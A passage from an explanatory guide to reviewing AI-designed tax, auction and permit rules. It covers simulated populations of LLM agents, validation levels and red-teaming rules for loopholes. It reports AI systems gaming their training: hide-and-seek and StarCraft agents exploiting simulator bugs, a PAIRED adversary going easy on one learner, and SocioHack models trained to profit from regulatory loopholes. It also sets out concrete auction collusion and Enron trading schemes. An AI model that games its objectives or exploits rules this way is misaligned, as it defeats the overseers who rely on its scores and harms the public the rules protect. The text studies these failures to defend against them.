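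The simulation also illustrates the Lucas critique. A standard analysis of the simulated workers' taxes and incomes would put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the Saez formula worked best with an assumed elasticity of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the difference to trade between workers. When the tax on incomes above 204 coins went up, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although neither had an income near 204 coins.

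Zheng and colleagues argue that their method doesn't suffer from the Lucas critique, because the participants adapt to the policy. That is right for the choices the program contains. Simulated workers could move income between years, but they couldn't emigrate or hide income, so the planner's training didn't account for taxes that drive people abroad. The workers also pursued the goal the researchers gave them. Koster and colleagues' redistribution rule, trained on rational players of this kind, had failed with real voters. Zheng and colleagues said their results were not ready for real policy. They also couldn't give an intuitive explanation of the planner's rates, so a legislature would have had little besides the simulation to go on.

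### Language models as taxpayers

Newer simulations use LLM agents, which need no special training and can play people with different jobs and opinions. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), 100 simulated workers choose how many hours to work each week. Their skills follow a distribution based on US Census data, and each has a written persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. A planner, also a language model, can change the rate in each tax bracket by up to 20 percentage points per tax year. The workers and the planner learn from records of earlier results that the program adds to their prompts, without any change to the models' weights.

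The planner reached 62 percent of the best achievable welfare when the tax year lasted 8 steps, and 90 percent when it lasted 128. Part of the difference may be because the runs with short years were also shorter overall. But workers needed about 120 steps to finish adjusting to new rates, so a test that stops early measures only their first reaction.

Contrary to the study's abstract, the detailed results show that the planner improved welfare less than the Saez formula did. With seven tax brackets, the planner's rates raised welfare by 93 percent over current US rates, while a Saez-style schedule raised it by 114 percent. The Saez schedule also did better with three brackets. The two methods were not independent, because the researchers used the planner's solution as the starting point for finding the Saez rates. The large gains over US rates mean less than they seem to, because nobody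 designed the US tax code for the study's goal. The welfare measure weights people by the inverse of their income, and the simulated government returns all its revenue as equal payments.

Karten and colleagues acknowledge that using 100 workers and a single small model, with 8 billion parameters, limits what they can conclude. A group that makes up one in a thousand taxpayers would be missing from about 90 percent of random samples of 100, which is a serious gap when testing a tax on very high incomes. Adding workers wouldn't solve the problem of using one model for everyone. If the model tends to overreact to tax changes, so will all the personas, and the error won't average out. Workers' skills are also fixed, so nobody can respond to a tax by dropping out of a training course. The small sample and fixed skills would still be limits even if each persona behaved like a real taxpayer, which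 needs a separate check.

### Language models in matching markets

For some mechanisms, researchers can compare simulated participants with people. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash take part in markets that matched five applicants with five places. Each applicant knew everyone's preferences and submitted a ranking, which could be honest or not. The study covered five mechanisms and ran each combination of mechanism, model, preferences and setting 100 times.

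In deferred acceptance, each applicant applies to its first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps its best applicant and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice, and so on. Applicants can't gain by lying about their preferences. An efficiency-adjusted version removes some applications that block other people's matches without helping the applicant, and runs the process again. It can give applicants better matches, but they can sometimes gain by lying. In random serial dictatorship, applicants take turns choosing, in random order.

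| Mechanism | Can a lie pay? | Honest rankings, LLM agents | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | Sometimes | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The human figures come from earlier experiments, and the last row is only a rough comparison because the instructions differed. In the first two rows, LLM agents were more honest under deferred acceptance, while people were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted version. A school board that wanted honest rankings and relied on the simulation would therefore choose the mechanism that did worse with people.

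The models sometimes named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither, presumably because their training data included the economics literature. A new AI-designed mechanism has no such literature, so high honesty in a famous mechanism is weak evidence of honesty in a new one. The models were also less honest when the market was about jobs instead of schools, even though the rules were identical. They were less honest, too, in another truthful mechanism, top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect trade their priorities. Gemini was less honest there than in the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, where lying can benefit an applicant.

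Hoshino and colleagues were mainly interested in markets where people let AI systems apply on their behalf, and the LLM figures are the relevant ones for those markets. A reviewer should therefore find out who will submit the rankings before deciding which participants to simulate.

### Simulation before a real launch

The US government used simulations to prepare one of the most complicated auctions ever held. In 2012, Congress authorized the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to buy back some of the frequencies held by television stations and resell them to wireless companies, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains. In the buying half of this "incentive auction", the FCC offered stations money to go off the air and lowered its offers each round. A station that declined stayed on the air, and the FCC had to fit it into a smaller set of channels without causing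 interference. The FCC repeatedly had to check whether the remaining stations would fit, which was a hard computing problem.

Kearns and Dworkin (2014), in *A Computational Study of Feasible Repackings in the FCC Incentive Auctions*, estimated how much spectrum the FCC's incentive auction could free up under various assumptions about which stations would take part. According to *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017), the FCC simulated the auction to validate its design and shared the resulting channel-fitting problems with the researchers building the software to solve them. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) found that this software greatly improved the simulated results, and that the FCC's method of scoring stations made the spectrum significantly cheaper to buy.

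For the selling half, *A Computational and Experimental Examination of the FCC Incentive Auction* compared a proposed format with the traditional one in simulations with automated bidders and in laboratory experiments with people. The proposed format needed fewer rounds in the simulations, but it reduced efficiency and revenue in both tests. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement is stronger evidence than more runs of either one would be.

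The 2016–2017 auction removed 14 channels from television and sold 70 MHz of spectrum for wireless internet, as Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2020) report in *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*. The simulations in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* freed up 84 MHz every time, the same amount as the real auction. This match is less impressive than it looks, because the study came out after the auction had ended and simulated only the half in which the FCC bought spectrum from television stations. The FCC first tried to free up 126 MHz and had to lower its target three times because wireless companies weren't offering enough to cover the cost, which a simulation of the stations alone could not have predicted.

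The study also assumed that a station would take part whenever the opening offer exceeded its value. But a company that owned several stations might have kept one out of the auction to drive up the price of the others. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* lists participation, station values and spectrum targets among the assumptions that still needed testing.

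Another weakness appeared at the end of the auction, when wireless companies that had bought generic blocks of spectrum bid for specific frequencies. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* cites research showing that this last stage often brought in little money, and three times brought in none. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves pricing, which generalizes the second-price auction, can cause this. Suppose one company offers 10 for frequencies A and B together, while two others offer 10 each, one for A and one for B. The two single bids win. Without either one of the winners, the other companies could still obtain a total value of 10, the same as they get with that winner present. Both winners therefore pay nothing, even though a rival offered 10. Simulations of the buying half stop long before this stage.

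### Why designers find a simulator's errors

The simulator errors discussed so far have been accidental. But a simulator's score is only a proxy for how a design would perform with real participants, so a designer optimized inside the simulator may have learned to exploit its errors.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their developers. In one, teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. The hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them through the walls at just the right angle. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, which worked because the program let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

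In another case, researchers were training agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. The scores rose as expected, but when the researchers watched the battles, they found that the agents were running out of the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well. A reviewer who looks only at a simulation's final scores would miss a problem like this, so it helps to read through a few individual runs.

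In the closest parallel to rule design, researchers trained a neural network to imitate the game Doom and then trained a player inside the imitation. The player found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever shooting, but they don't work in the real game. Simulated taxpayers that a network has learned from data could have similar flaws. A designer might find an odd tax rule under which the simulated taxpayers never avoid tax, only because no taxpayer in the data had faced such a rule.

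*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) already takes this approach to mechanism design, including for tax policy. It trains a designer largely inside a learned model of the participants. The method outperformed others in simulated settings and needed fewer trials with the actual participants. But it assumes each participant has fixed traits and a fixed way of responding to rules, so the Lucas critique applies if people develop new strategies.

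High average accuracy doesn't prevent exploitation. Suppose a simulator predicts the effects of 999 tax schedules perfectly and overrates one by 50 percent. Its average error is only 0.05 percent, but a designer that searches all 1,000 schedules may well choose the one that is wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore train simulators to minimize the worst error that an optimizer could find:

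$$\min_{\hat{M}} \max_{\pi} \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M}) \right|$$

Here $M$ is the real world, $\hat{M}$ is the simulator, $\pi$ is a strategy, and $V_\pi$ is how well the strategy does. An adversary looks for situations where the simulator's predictions are most wrong. The researchers collect real data from those situations, retrain the simulator and repeat.

On five simulated robotics tasks, this cut errors in the most sensitive situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2, although average error rose on one task. In a further experiment, the researchers trained controllers entirely inside simulators trained this way. These controllers performed almost optimally on all four tasks in the real environment, while those from conventionally trained simulators failed on three.

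The "real" environment in these experiments was a physics program, which could supply a million steps of new data. Dann and colleagues note that their guarantee doesn't hold if the data don't cover the situations an adversary would reach. For a tax, covering those situations could mean imposing strange tax schedules on real people to see how they respond. A water authority that sells one permit a year would wait decades for enough data.

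### Making a simulation harder to exploit

A reviewer can make a simulator's errors harder to exploit by having a second team write its own simulator from the specification, without seeing the vendor's code. The two programs probably won't contain the same bugs, so a rule that depends on a bug should do well in only one of them.

Comparing independent simulators can also reveal that a conclusion depends on an assumption. The economy without taxes was always the most productive in the AI Economist, but it was the least productive of the four systems tested in *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which simulated 50 households with a language model. This may be partly because *TaxAgent* measures productivity by average wealth. A legislature that saw only one of these results could be far too confident about the effect of a tax cut. Agreement between the simulators would be weaker evidence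 than disagreement, because both could leave out the same thing. For example, neither lets people move abroad.

The reviewer can also choose the test's parameters after the vendor has submitted its proposal and keep them secret, as with any other held-out check. For the permit auction, these might include the number of farms, how much each farm values a permit, and the timing of droughts. A rule that the vendor had tuned to 30 farms could then be tested with three. But changing the parameters won't expose a mistake in the simulation's structure. If every version assumes that farms don't care who else gets a permit, no choice of parameters will show what happens when two of the farms are competitors.

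Adversarial participants, which try to make the rule fail instead of maximizing their own gains, can show how much damage is possible and what it would cost the attacker. In the vendor's auction, with the other bids at 10 and 8, Farm C could take the permit from Farm A by bidding 11. It would pay 10, receive a rebate of 3.33 and lose 1.67 overall. The board can then ask whether anyone would gain more than 1.67 by keeping the water from Farm A.

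The reviewer should supply these adversaries, because an adversary can end up helping the side it is supposed to test. Dharna and colleagues describe a training method called PAIRED, in which an adversary sets challenges for two learners and earns a reward when one does much better than the other. In a robotics task, the adversary seemed to tell the learners apart. It made the task easy for one and nearly impossible for the other, which earned a high reward without producing a useful challenge. A vendor's adversaries could similarly go easy on the vendor's own rule, so they shouldn't be able to tell which proposal they are facing.

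Even a well-designed adversary can use only the actions that someone has programmed. If the program allows each farm one bid, no simulated farmer will enter a second bid under a cousin's name.

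## Judging whether a simulated population behaves like a real one

LLM agents can come up with actions that no programmer listed. A language model prompted with the permit auction's rules and a description of a farmer might well propose entering a second bid under a cousin's name. This flexibility attracts governments because an economist simulating how drivers would respond to a carbon tax would otherwise have to write decision rules for each kind of driver, which takes a lot of expert knowledge. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) proposes replacing these hand-written rules with language models, which can respond to a policy described in plain language. The reviewer must then check whether the models respond as real people would.

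### Building a simulated town

Suppose the water authority is considering a drought surcharge. Each of the 100 households in the town downstream would pay $20 in any month when it used more than 12,000 gallons. A team could simulate the town like this:

1. Write a persona for each household, with details such as income, garden size and opinion of the authority, so that the group as a whole matches census or survey data. Interviews can add habits and reasons that a census lacks.
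2. Give each agent a memory. The program saves events as text and puts the most relevant, recent or important ones into the agent's prompt.
3. Each month, show the agent the rule, its bill and any messages from neighbors, and ask what it will do.
4. Have ordinary code work out the consequences. An agent may announce that it will drill a well, but the code has to check that the household owns land and can afford one.

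*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated populations that range from 25 agents in a virtual town to more than 10,000. Detailed personas can make an agent's predictions more accurate. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) used a survey of Dutch social-housing tenants to describe each persona's transaction costs, meaning the time and trouble a change involves. With these personas and a reasoning step, GPT-3.5 predicted tenants' responses considerably better than it did without a persona.

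### Levels of validation

A simulated town can resemble the real one in some respects and not in others, so a vendor who calls a simulation "validated" should say in which respects it matches the real town.

| Level | Question about the town | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | Does an agent sound like a resident? | Interviews |
| Individual behavior | Does an agent with one household's profile use as much water as that household? | That household's meter |
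| Group differences | Do renters and owners differ as much as they really do? | Meter readings by group |
| Interaction | Do tips and complaints spread between neighbors as they really do? | Records from an earlier drought |
| Aggregate outcomes | Does the town's total use match? | The town's total |
| Response to a policy change | Does use fall by the right amount when the surcharge starts? | The change after an earlier surcharge |

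The board needs the simulation to match the real population in the last row, and a match in the other rows doesn't guarantee that. Suppose 50 households use 6,000 gallons a month and 50 use 14,000, so the average is 10,000. If the authority introduced the surcharge, 10 of the heavy users would cut back to 12,000 gallons and the other 40 would pay it. In Simulation A, every household uses 10,000 gallons. Simulation B has the right mix of light and heavy users, but all 50 heavy users cut back under the surcharge.

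| | Average use now | Households over the limit now | Average use with surcharge | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real town | 10,000 | 50 | 9,800 | 200 |
| Simulation A | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Simulation B | 10,000 | 50 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

Both simulations match the average exactly. Simulation B also matches the full spread of current use, but it overstates the saving by a factor of five. More data on current use wouldn't reveal this error, because the error is in how the simulated households respond to a price.

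Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) argue in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that a model that only reproduces a pattern can't be used to test an intervention. They use an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers. Most people don't multiply that way, so the sticks wouldn't help predict which problems people get wrong. Zhao and colleagues also argue that researchers often present evidence about individual agents as if it validated the whole simulation.

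### Believable agents are weak evidence

Much of the published validation is at the lowest level. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which LLM agents stood in for people and interacted with each other. In 22 of them, the main validation was subjective. For example, the researchers asked judges whether the agents seemed human, or argued that the results looked like a familiar social pattern. Fifteen studies used only subjective validation. Some had a language model judge whether the agents were realistic, and most relied on a single run.

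Sounding human is now an easy test for a language model to pass. Taillandier and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human participant 73 percent of the time. Larooij and Törnberg point out that researchers often validate something irrelevant to the simulation's purpose. Social media simulations are usually built to test changes to a platform's algorithm. The effects of those changes depend on when and how users react to one another, but researchers tend to check whether the posts read like real ones.

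Practice may be improving. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 recent studies, most of which compared their results with real data. But fewer than half checked whether the agents varied as much as people do, and most of those that checked found too little variation. Wu and colleagues call this the "average persona" problem. In one number-choosing game, GPT-4 picked the same popular numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but picked the less popular ones much less often than people did.

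Simulation A is an extreme case of this problem, because a surcharge on heavy users has no effect in a town without heavy users. The study of Dutch tenants similarly found that moderate responses were easier to predict than extreme ones. Extreme responses may matter most to a board that wants to know who will refuse to pay. Telling the model to play more distinctive characters is not a reliable fix, because it can produce caricatures, according to Taillandier and colleagues.

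Interaction between agents can reduce the variety further. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which agents copied earlier likes and dislikes more than people do. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that networks of LLM agents drift toward consensus. In its own simulation of a 2024 US program for AI research, agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership, whereas the real companies made separate commitments to the government. A simulated town might similarly agree on a surcharge that residents of a real town would dispute.

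### Does the result survive a change of format?

Simulated populations can also be fragile. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Two agents played ten rounds, and the researchers ran each version 30 times.

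Every agent's persona described a strategic player who wants to maximize its payoff, and the researchers changed only whether the description was a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. GPT-5.2 agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the paragraph. The gap due to format was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation, but changing how the program displayed past rounds made little difference. It would have been hard to predict which of these choices mattered.

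Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. Starting with a slightly more segregated network raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 46 to 54 percent, and lengthening each agent's feed from 5 to 10 posts raised it from 54 to 57 percent. These changes differ from a change of layout, such as describing a household in a table instead of a paragraph, which has no effect on a real household's water use. Real networks vary in how segregated they are, so a realistic simulation should respond to segregation, and a reviewer can use the results to see where a conclusion applies.

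Ye and colleagues recommend matching the audit to the claim, with modest checks for a simulation that only generates ideas and the strongest checks for one that supports a policy. They answer the objection that every research method is sensitive to its setup by noting that other fields have standard ways to test for that sensitivity. They acknowledge that testing every design choice is impractical, and suggest starting with the choices most likely to affect the claim and reporting which ones were not tested.

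DeepSeek's agents barely reacted to the format, but a stable result can still be wrong. Testing whether they cooperate as often as people do requires a separate comparison with people.

### Comparing simulated effects with real experiments

The most direct test of the last level is to simulate an experiment whose results are known. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) does this with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each participant saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. The experimenters measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, using a task that earned up to eight planted trees. Li and Ji gave three language models each participant's profile and any message the participant had seen, and asked how the participant would respond. They compared the models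 with ordinary regressions fitted to real responses.

| Method | Error in individual responses (points out of 100) | Error in a message's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Language models given only the profile | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |
| Also given responses from similar people | 22.8–25.0 | Higher than with only the profile in 8 of 9 comparisons |
| Also told to reason from a theory of environmental behavior | Mixed | 5.4–5.8 |

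The language models predicted individual responses almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were twice as large. A team that chose the prompt that best reproduced people's responses would have chosen the one in the third row, which usually made the estimated effects less accurate. For Claude 3 Haiku, that prompt raised the error in the estimated effect on action from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Across countries, the realism of the simulated responses was only weakly correlated with the accuracy of the estimated effects (a correlation of 0.10).

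One cause is that people often don't act on their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the participants but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated responses. A simulated resident who approves of saving water may therefore be too likely to save it, as in Simulation B. This can't be the whole explanation, because the theory-based prompt raised the correlation to 0.75 and still gave the best estimates of effects.

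Li and Ji tested small models that are now old, and only on climate questions, though they found similar results in two other climate experiments. Newer models might do better, but a vendor would have to show this by predicting effects, not just by producing realistic responses.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments, but only 46 to 63 percent of the interaction effects, where one factor changes the effect of another. A board that asks whether a surcharge affects renters more than owners is asking about an interaction effect. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) tested 45 hypotheses from twelve studies. When people had shown an effect, half of the simulated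 results showed none or the opposite. Excluding effects near zero, 54 percent of the simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the real size. GPT-4 may have done better partly because its training data could have included some of the published results.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that some researchers suggest using language models only to rank options, because the models tend to exaggerate effects. The authority could simulate 20 versions of the surcharge and test the three most promising on real households. It would still risk discarding a good version, because simulations also get the direction of some effects wrong.

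### More capable models may be less like people

More capable language models can be worse stand-ins for people in games of strategy. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with 411 people who had played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against bots with exploitable patterns. Playing the same bots, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people and detected the patterns sooner. A smaller open model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on.

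The researchers then used AlphaEvolve to find short programs that predicted each player's moves. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. Gemini's also tracked which move tended to follow which, and GPT 5.1's tracked longer patterns. The programs predicted moves much better than a standard model from behavioral economics, though they may not describe how the players actually decide.

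Predicting rivals' bids would also let a farm profit from the vendor's original permit auction, by bidding just below the winner. LLM farms might learn to do this within a few rounds, while real farmers might take years or never try. The simulation would then be useful as a stress test but would poorly forecast how farmers bid. LLM agents can also be less strategic than people. In Hoshino and colleagues' matching markets, they were more honest.

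### Should governments use simulated populations?

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues for strict limits and warns about accurate simulations as well as inaccurate ones. An accurate model of the crowd at a large event could help officials plan an evacuation or help an attacker do the most harm. An accurate model of immigrants' behavior could improve public services or make deportations more effective. Inaccurate simulations are hard to detect because nobody can observe what would have happened under a rule that was never adopted.

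Luo and colleagues set three preconditions. First, officials should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings, since the data used to check them may reflect past discrimination. Second, the people simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes, and should be able to contest the results. In the surcharge example, renters might point out that they can't fix their landlords' leaking pipes, a constraint the personas had left out. Third, the public record should show who made each important choice, and someone other than the party that commissioned the simulation should validate it.

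*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) provides the best case for using simulated populations. The researchers spent 16 months working with a university's emergency preparedness team. Their first simulation showed 100 agents spreading rumors online during a lockdown. The team doubted its value because they had no way to check it. The researchers then switched to simulating the annual graduation ceremony, which the team knew well and could watch.

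The simulation at first included only students and coordinators, and the officials soon noticed that it lacked people with disabilities and the volunteers who direct the crowd, among others. When the researchers observed the real ceremony, they found that relatives made up more than half the crowd and that students looking for their families caused the worst congestion. After the researchers added families and expanded the simulation to about 13,000 agents, the officials agreed that it matched the usual 20-minute exit and began to trust it for emergencies.

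In a simulated severe-weather evacuation, moving the volunteers made little difference, but opening another exit cut the time to evacuate 80 percent of the crowd by 23 percent. The university adopted two other proposals, on training volunteers and on separate procedures for different emergencies, and sent the exit proposal for a feasibility review.

This is good evidence that a simulation can help officials notice what they have overlooked, but weaker evidence that the evacuation forecasts are right. A routine exit is the combined result of many people's behavior, and people may behave differently during a bomb threat. Ordinary code also controlled how the agents walked, so a realistic exit may be due more to that code than to the language model's decisions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed no real emergency and didn't test whether the changes made anyone safer.

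The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Li and colleagues expect simulations to be most useful when a familiar event recurs, officials can change something about it, and the results are practical, such as waiting times. They are more doubtful about simulations in areas such as national security and online misinformation. Their method also depended on participation, though mainly by five officials rather than by the students and families being simulated. Better volunteer training does little harm if the simulation is wrong, but a surcharge costs people money, so Luo and colleagues' conditions seem reasonable for a surcharge.

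### A checklist for the reviewer

1. Write down the exact claim that the simulation supports, such as "the surcharge will cut use by at least 5 percent", and which level of validation it needs.
2. Ask the vendor to predict the effect of a real rule change, preferably one from after the model's training data ends, so that the model can't have learned the result.
3. Compare the prediction with simpler ones, such as a regression or an assumption of no change.
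4. Check the spread of behavior and the results for each affected group as well as the average.
5. Repeat the simulation many times with reformatted personas and with models from several developers. Reject the claim if changes that shouldn't matter reverse it.
6. Show the simulation to the people it represents and ask who or what is missing.
7. Have someone other than the vendor run these checks, and publish what they didn't test.
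8. If no comparable rule change exists, use the simulation only to choose what to test on real people.

### When the designer and the public share a model

These checks are less reliable if the same model, or a similar one, both writes the rule and simulates the public. Suppose a vendor's AI designer writes 1,000 versions of the surcharge and submits the one that the most simulated households support. If simulated households favor a certain style of explanation more than real ones do, the winning draft will probably use that style. A designer built on the same model may use it even without comparing drafts. Adding households doesn't help, because the same model generates every household's response and so they all share its bias.

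When Li and Ji removed or reversed the persuasive content of a message, the simulated effects on belief and policy support generally changed in the expected direction, but the effects on action followed no consistent pattern. These results suggest that a designer could raise simulated support by writing more persuasively, without making real households any more likely to save water.

Simulating the public with another company's model may not solve the problem. In Wang and colleagues' study, the programs that described Gemini's play also predicted GPT 5.1's play well, and vice versa, but they predicted people's play less well. But the models in Ye and colleagues' study differed greatly in how sensitive they were to format, so using several models should expose some errors. Neither study tested a designer that writes rules, and the size of the effect in that case is unknown.

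The authority can test whether the vendor's wording inflates support for the surcharge among the simulated households. A staff member rewrites the surcharge in plain words without changing the rule, and the team shows each version to the simulated households. Suppose support falls from 80 percent for the vendor's version to 55 percent for the plain one. Real people respond to wording too, so the authority should also show both versions to a random sample of residents. If their support hardly differs between the two, most of the 25-point gap in the simulation came from the model responding to wording in a way that residents don't.

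## Attacking the rules to find loopholes

A simulation shows how people might behave under a rule while they pursue their ordinary goals. Someone who could make a lot of money from the rule will study it much harder. A red team does this before the rule takes effect. It consists of people or AI systems that the reviewer assigns to find ways of exploiting or breaking a proposal. For the permit rules, the water authority could proceed like this:

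1. List everyone who could profit from the rules, alone or together, and give each attacker one of these roles. Besides the farms, the list might include a consultant who advises all three of them and the official who opens the bids.
2. Give the attackers the full text, the other rules that apply to the same people, and a fixed budget.
3. Reward them for the profit they could make within the rules. Attackers who earn a fee per finding will submit many trivial ones.
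4. Record each exploit's steps, who gains and who loses, what the attacker has to know, and whether anyone would notice.
5. Have someone outside the team confirm that the exploit works.
6. Change the rule to remove the exploit's cause, and check the new version against the specification.
7. Attack again with some new attackers, up to a stopping point chosen in advance.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) looked for loopholes in the European Union's AI Act and counted only those that companies would have a financial reason to use. It searched in three places, which are equally good places to look for loopholes in the drought surcharge on households that use more than 12,000 gallons a month.

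| Where to look | Past example | Possible loophole in the surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals instead | A household fills its pool from a tanker truck |
| Exemptions | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research | If home businesses are exempt, a household registers one |
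| Categories | Chrysler designed a small car that counted as a light truck, which faced weaker environmental rules | A large house installs a second meter and counts as two households |

### California's electricity market

California opened a wholesale electricity market in 1998, after economists and engineers had spent years designing it. Utilities bought most of their power a day ahead on an exchange. A separate grid operator bought any power still needed at the last minute and paid companies to relieve crowded transmission lines.

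The first serious problem appeared within months. The operator had to buy a set amount of standby capacity whatever it cost, and in July 1998 the price reached $9,999 per megawatt. The operator responded by capping prices.

Traders found ways around the cap and other rules. Lawyers for the energy company Enron described several of them in memos that federal regulators published in 2002. The cap applied to power sold within California, but the operator sometimes paid more for imports, so traders could buy power in the state, send it to a neighboring state on paper, and sell it back as an import. Traders also scheduled power in the opposite direction to the flow on a crowded line, collected payments for relieving the crowding, and sent the same power back over lines that the operator didn't control, so no line became less crowded. In a third scheme, they reported customer demand that didn't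 exist so they would have surplus power to sell at the last minute.

Each rule made sense separately. The operator could see only the part of each trade on its own grid, so a red team would have had to follow the power across the state line to find the problem. Some of the schemes also depended on false reports, and several Enron traders later pleaded guilty to fraud. A red team should therefore record exploits that require lying if nobody can catch the lie.

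By December 2000, wholesale prices were about ten times what they had been a year earlier. Blackouts followed, and the state's largest utility filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. The trading schemes were only part of the cause. A drought had reduced hydroelectric power, and most customers paid frozen prices, so they had little reason to use less electricity. The economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak attributed 59 percent of the increase in wholesale spending between the summers of 1999 and 2000 to sellers' market power. A company with ten power plants can profit by shutting one down if this raises the price that the other nine receive. A red team that looked only for ingenious tricks could have missed this simpler strategy.

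### Attacking the repaired permit auction

The proof that the repaired permit auction is truthful covers only cases where a single farm changes its bid. Each farm's rebate is a third of the lower of the other two bids, so farms can raise each other's rebates.

Suppose Farm C bids just under 8 instead of 5. It still loses, and its own rebate stays at 2.67, but the rebates of Farms A and B each rise from 1.67 to almost 2.67. If Farm B pays Farm C 0.50 for doing this, both are better off. Farm C can't win the permit as long as Farm B bids 8. Farm B takes the risk. If Farm A bids low and Farm B wins, Farm B pays up to 3 more for the permit.

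The table shows this deal and two others.

| Bids of A, B and C | Side payment | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | Left for the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 5 (honest) | None | 3.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 10, 8, just under 8 | B pays C 0.50 | 4.67 | 2.17 | 3.17 | 0 |
| 10, just under 10, just under 10 | None | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 10, 5, 5 | A pays B 1.50 | 5.17 | 3.17 | 1.67 | 0 |

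In the third row, Farms B and C both gain without paying each other anything, which would make the deal hard to prove. Neither would gain by breaking its promise, because its own bid doesn't affect its rebate. But they need to know roughly what Farm A will bid. If Farm A bid only 9, one of them would win the permit at a price of almost 10, which is more than the permit is worth to either farm.

The last row is ordinary bid rigging, which is possible in any second-price auction. Farm B would have lost anyway, so lowering its bid costs it nothing and saves Farm A 3. In all three deals, the town loses the 2 the board had planned to spend on pipes.

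A single farm can also gain by bidding under two names. With four bidders, Cavallo's rule pays each one a quarter of the second-highest of the other three bids. If Farm B enters a second bid of just under 8 under a cousin's name, each of its two rebates is about 2, so it gets about 4 in total instead of 1.67.

The board could ask for a stronger theorem that covers groups of farms, but it would probably have to give up some of the auction's other properties to get one. It could also find out how likely collusion is. Three neighbors who meet every week can arrange it much more easily than 30 strangers.

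### Training a model to profit from rules

A person can find these deals with pencil and paper when there are only three bids. Long regulations take more searching, and AI systems can now do much of it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the remaining 20 move those invented regulations into fictional worlds.

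Training repeats the following steps:

1. A language model reads a regulation, its own role and the scoring system. As an airline passenger, for example, it earns 1 point for each dollar saved and 50 for arriving. The prompt doesn't tell it to look for loopholes.
2. The model writes a group of plans.
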